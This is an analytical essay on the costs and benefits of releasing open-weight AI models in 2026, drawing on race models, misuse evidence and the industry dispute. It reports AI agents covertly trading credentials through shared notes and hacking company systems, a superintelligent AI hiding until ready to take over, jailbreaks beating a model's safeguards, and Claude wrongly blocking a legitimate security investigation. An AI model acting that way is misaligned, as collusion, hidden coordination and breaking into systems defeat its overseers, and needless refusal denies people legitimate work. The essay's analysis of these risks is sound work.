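| Criminals misuse the model | Serious, but small beside the question of who wins | Just as serious, and probably the largest cost |
| Nobody can recall the weights | True | True |
| Users do not depend on one company | Lasts only as long as the winner allows | A large benefit that could last |
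| Access is cheaper | Useful until someone wins | Useful for as long as open models stay competitive |
| Outsiders can do safety research | Very valuable if they finish before the takeoff | Valuable, with more time to use the results |

Each release also adds less harm when rival developers have similar capabilities. If another developer would publish an equally capable model in two months, releasing one now gives criminals access two months earlier. This is a fair argument for any single developer, but if every developer relies on it, dangerous abilities will spread as fast as if nobody had considered the harm.

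### How the size of the prize affects safety

A developer who expects to lose everything by coming second has a strong reason to skip safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

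In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and a team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins. Enmity can also represent the advantage of being first. A company that expects to catch up within months loses little by coming second, so its e is low.

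Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because a rival's AI would have been equally likely to work. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

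- se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Halving the enmity therefore doubles the level of safety until it reaches the maximum, while doubling the number of teams halves it.

If every team knows the others' capabilities and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ, the best team always wins, and its safety is Δ/e, again up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it can win with a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety below 0.3. The runner-up would gain nothing by this, because it values a rival's success half as much as its own, so a 30 per cent chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60 per cent chance of the rival's. If enmity were 1, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead.

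With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities public | Five teams, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 42% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% | 23% | 45% |

A smaller prize for being first makes all of these races safer. Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, but it can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than taking risks. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many competitors.

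Openness can lower e, because the losers get the technology too, but it also lowers μ by bringing the teams' capabilities closer together, and it may let more teams join. Two teams with μ and e both at 1 have a safety level of 0.5. If release halves both μ and e, safety stays at 0.5, but if it also raises the number of teams to four, safety falls to 0.25. Release therefore reduces corner-cutting only if the fall in e outweighs the effects of closer capabilities and any added teams. The cost of chips helps by limiting how many new teams can join.

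The model includes only the winner's AI, which makes sense if the first AI determines the outcome. Without a large first-mover advantage, the second and third AIs also matter. Their developers may be careless even when nobody is racing, since low enmity does not help if a developer fails to see the danger.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a newer model, *Racing to Ruin*, in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. In the model, progress by two companies raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end the profits of both. If they trust each other very little, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust, two rational companies will almost certainly stop.

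*Racing to Ruin* finds that good information about a rival can make a pause possible, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' older model, public information makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because companies in the newer model can respond to what they see, while teams in the older one choose their level of safety only once. Even in the newer model, better information can make a pause harder, because each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped. Open development would let rivals see a great deal, so its effect on a pause could depend on how much they already trust one another.

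### Whether openness removes the advantage

Being first might bring little advantage because developers publish their work. A leader that could have stayed six months ahead by keeping its work secret might be only one month ahead if it publishes. The lack of a large first-mover advantage would then be partly a result of publishing, even though people use it to assess whether developers should publish.

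It therefore matters why the advantage is small. If progress is slow or soon reaches a limit, rivals will catch up whatever the leader publishes, and closing a project barely changes the balance of power. If rivals keep up only because the leaders share their work, the balance will last only while that sharing continues, so preventing domination is again one of the main benefits of release, even though nobody is close to dominating.

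None of the leading developers releases its strongest model, so published weights are not what keeps them close together in 2026. Open releases by followers may still reduce the value of being first by taking business from the leaders. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites Mozilla figures showing that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4 per cent of the money. Without this competition, the leaders would probably have earned more and could have spent some of it on chips. But closed developers, including the leaders, still collect nearly all the revenue, so the competition has not stopped the leaders from outspending everyone else.

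Openness also can't remove an advantage that comes from hardware, and a developer can exploit it by reading everyone else's work and publishing none of its own. Bostrom thought early openness might create a norm, or commitments that developers could not easily abandon. Developers would then have less reason to hurry, since those who lost the race would still share in the benefits. OpenAI's history suggests that a norm alone is too weak. Rivals could probably rely on a developer's promise of openness only if a contract or law made it binding.

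### Whether many AIs would keep one another in check

Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain a bad one seems more realistic if no AI can get far ahead. But Bostrom pointed out that even if there are several AIs, none of them will necessarily act in people's interests. Early humans competed fiercely with one another, but this did not help the other human-like species of their time.

He also expected open development to make AIs more alike, because developers would use the same code instead of writing their own. Suppose there are five AIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that makes it turn against people. If the flaws are independent and one sound AI can stop the others, the chance that people lose control is 1 in 100,000, because all five would have to be flawed. If all five are versions of one published model and share its flaws, the chance rises to 1 in 10.

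This assumes that defence is at least as easy as attack, so that sound AIs can contain flawed ones. If a single flawed AI could do irreparable harm before the others stopped it, five independent designs would be worse than five copies of one design, because the chance that at least one AI was flawed would be 41 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

Bostrom doubted that defence would always be strong enough. He imagined a future in which engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap and protecting the environment from it is extremely expensive. The more people who could make one, the more likely somebody would be to release it, perhaps by accident. Publishing weights increases this risk more than having many developers does, because it adds everyone who can run the model to the people who might make one.

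AIs might also work together against people. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had started leaving one another notes in a shared file store. Clark recounts that they used the notes to exchange credentials and hacking techniques, then broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The agents were trying to complete their tasks, and cooperating helped. They all belonged to one company, so the incident is only weak evidence that AIs from rival developers would do the same.

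The same incident also supports Altman's side by showing that an AI its user controls can be a better defence than a more capable one that refuses to help. Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with Claude, but Claude's safeguards mistook the work for an attempted attack and blocked it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company used open-weight models instead.

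Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that a balance between several AIs would last. One could make a breakthrough, or they could interact in ways nobody expected, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. He thought such an arrangement might work if the AIs had different goals and competed for customers as companies do, provided a state was strong enough to enforce the law against them. Without such a state, people might end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a powerful neighbour.

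Many independent owners would also find it harder to agree on anything. Bostrom worried, for example, that they would copy digital workers until each one earned only enough to cover its running costs. If those workers were conscious, they might suffer, and any country that passed laws to protect them could lose business to countries that did not.

These are serious objections to relying on a balance between AIs, but weaker objections to release. Bostrom preferred a world that could solve such problems together, and he thought it might be easier to reach if fewer people had advanced AI at first. If there is no large first-mover advantage, several developers will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes weights. Keeping models closed still makes agreement easier, because a million downloaders can't negotiate the way ten companies can.

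### What users and researchers gain

People who run a model on their own computers do not have to send their data to its developer. The developer also cannot change the model without warning or withdraw it, which AISI counts among the benefits of open weights. A hospital that has spent a year testing a model can keep using that model. An open model can provide most of these benefits even if it is six months behind the best model in the world.

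Using an open model can also be much cheaper, for criminals as well as legitimate users. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that the most capable models should be open by default. Otherwise, it says, workers and small businesses would have to rent their tools from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". It also argues that people who know a field are best placed to adapt a model to it, and reports that developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

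Open weights do not guarantee this independence. Krikorian thinks control is moving to the software around the model, which stores what an agent remembers and controls what it can do. A business that can replace its model but cannot move those memories is still tied to a supplier. Krikorian compares users of this software to farmers who bought tractors but could not repair them because the manufacturer kept control of the software.

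Safety researchers need weights for some experiments, including AISI's work on model transparency. Anyone can run these experiments on an open model without asking permission. But if some faults appear only in the most capable models, researchers will not find them in open models that are months behind. For those faults, supervised access to closed models would be more useful.

### Misuse and weights that nobody can recall

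The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options for every copy. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

The clearest evidence so far comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at exploiting security flaws. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than five months later, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that this model can also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in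 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Z.ai did delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry still places GLM-5.3 well behind the leading closed models, so defenders kept some advantage.

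That advantage is less useful when defenders are slow to install fixes, because a better closed model does not help people whose software has not been updated yet. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this reliably against recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing.

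Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has long supported open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open in April. He reconsidered after "Black October", when researchers disclosed a wave of serious software flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software. Closed models find flaws too, so Black October does not show how much harm open weights add.

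Biological weapons may be a worse case, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software fix. CBS News reports that Anthropic caught people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported their accounts. Nobody could have monitored a downloaded model for the same use. But an attempt to misuse an AI does not show that the AI made an attack much easier.

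Since release is permanent, the best time to look for dangers is before it. Clark says that Thinking Machines used four outside testers for its open model Inkling, and also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, to see what a malicious user might get from it. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open models. The company has also considered leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data and releasing models in stages, starting with a service it can still switch off.

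### Why Alexander changed his mind

In August 2026, Alexander described himself as neutral about open weights. He had changed his mind mainly because most people who download a model have far too few chips to build a better one.

Some companies do build on downloaded weights. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* notes that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. But Anysphere was well funded and was improving a model for one kind of work, so this is only a small exception to Alexander's point.

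He is also reassured that closed models are about six months ahead. If their developers learn to control AI and open models are still dangerous, the closed AIs will have that long to warn people and help prepare a defence. On Astral Codex Ten, he adds that nobody knows how to align AI yet, so hobbyists would not be undoing a solution that the big companies already had.

Alexander expects criminals to use open weights for hacking and governments to then ban them. But he thinks campaigners should use their limited influence on dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide until it was ready, so people have to prepare for it in advance. Hackers and terrorists would probably cause smaller disasters first. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly, and that governments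 will panic at that earlier point.

One weakness of this plan is that a ban after the first disaster could stop later releases but could not delete the copies people already had of the model that caused it. Waiting is reasonable only if the harm that model and any others already public can do is limited.

A fast takeoff weakens the argument. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings, so people would have nine years to notice and react if deadliness doubled every year, but only nine months if it doubled every month. Bioterrorism is so rare, Alexander concedes, that there might be no attempts in those nine months, though he expects attempts to become more common as AI makes them easier.

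In a fast takeoff, the six-month lead would also mean a much larger gap in ability, and the closed AIs might find terrorists or design medicines far more quickly. But people would still need time to run trials, build factories and install software updates, and the next open model would be much more dangerous than the last. A lead large enough to protect everyone might also let the closed developers dominate them. Alexander's reassurance is therefore strongest when progress is fairly slow, or when we can be sure the closed developers will use their advantage well.

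### The argument over open weights in 2026

The dispute became public in July, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict these models prematurely. Despite its reported warnings, OpenAI signed the letter, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

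The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and let customers keep control of their own data and models. They accept that a developer cannot control weights after release, but say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also say relying on a few closed models is dangerous too, because these can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when good models are free.

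Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest too. In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

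Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might need only common materials while defenders need years. Alexander found Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, support for harmless open models could soon exclude the best ones. Amodei answered that tests should decide this case by case, but he admitted that they would have to be worldwide to work, which would require China's agreement.

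Krikorian objects that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. Some of them evidently were, since Anthropic has banned their Claude accounts. But he is right that closing American models does nothing about the Chinese weights people can already download. If people banned from a closed model can switch to an open one that is nearly as good, the ban only inconveniences them.

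American policy has so far mostly left open models unrestricted. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a plan for voluntary reviews of advanced AI that would exclude those models. In November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but NDTV reports that they had stopped short of restricting the models or punishing their developers. Disclosure might persuade some companies to change supplier, but it would not show whether a model is dangerous before its developer releases the weights.
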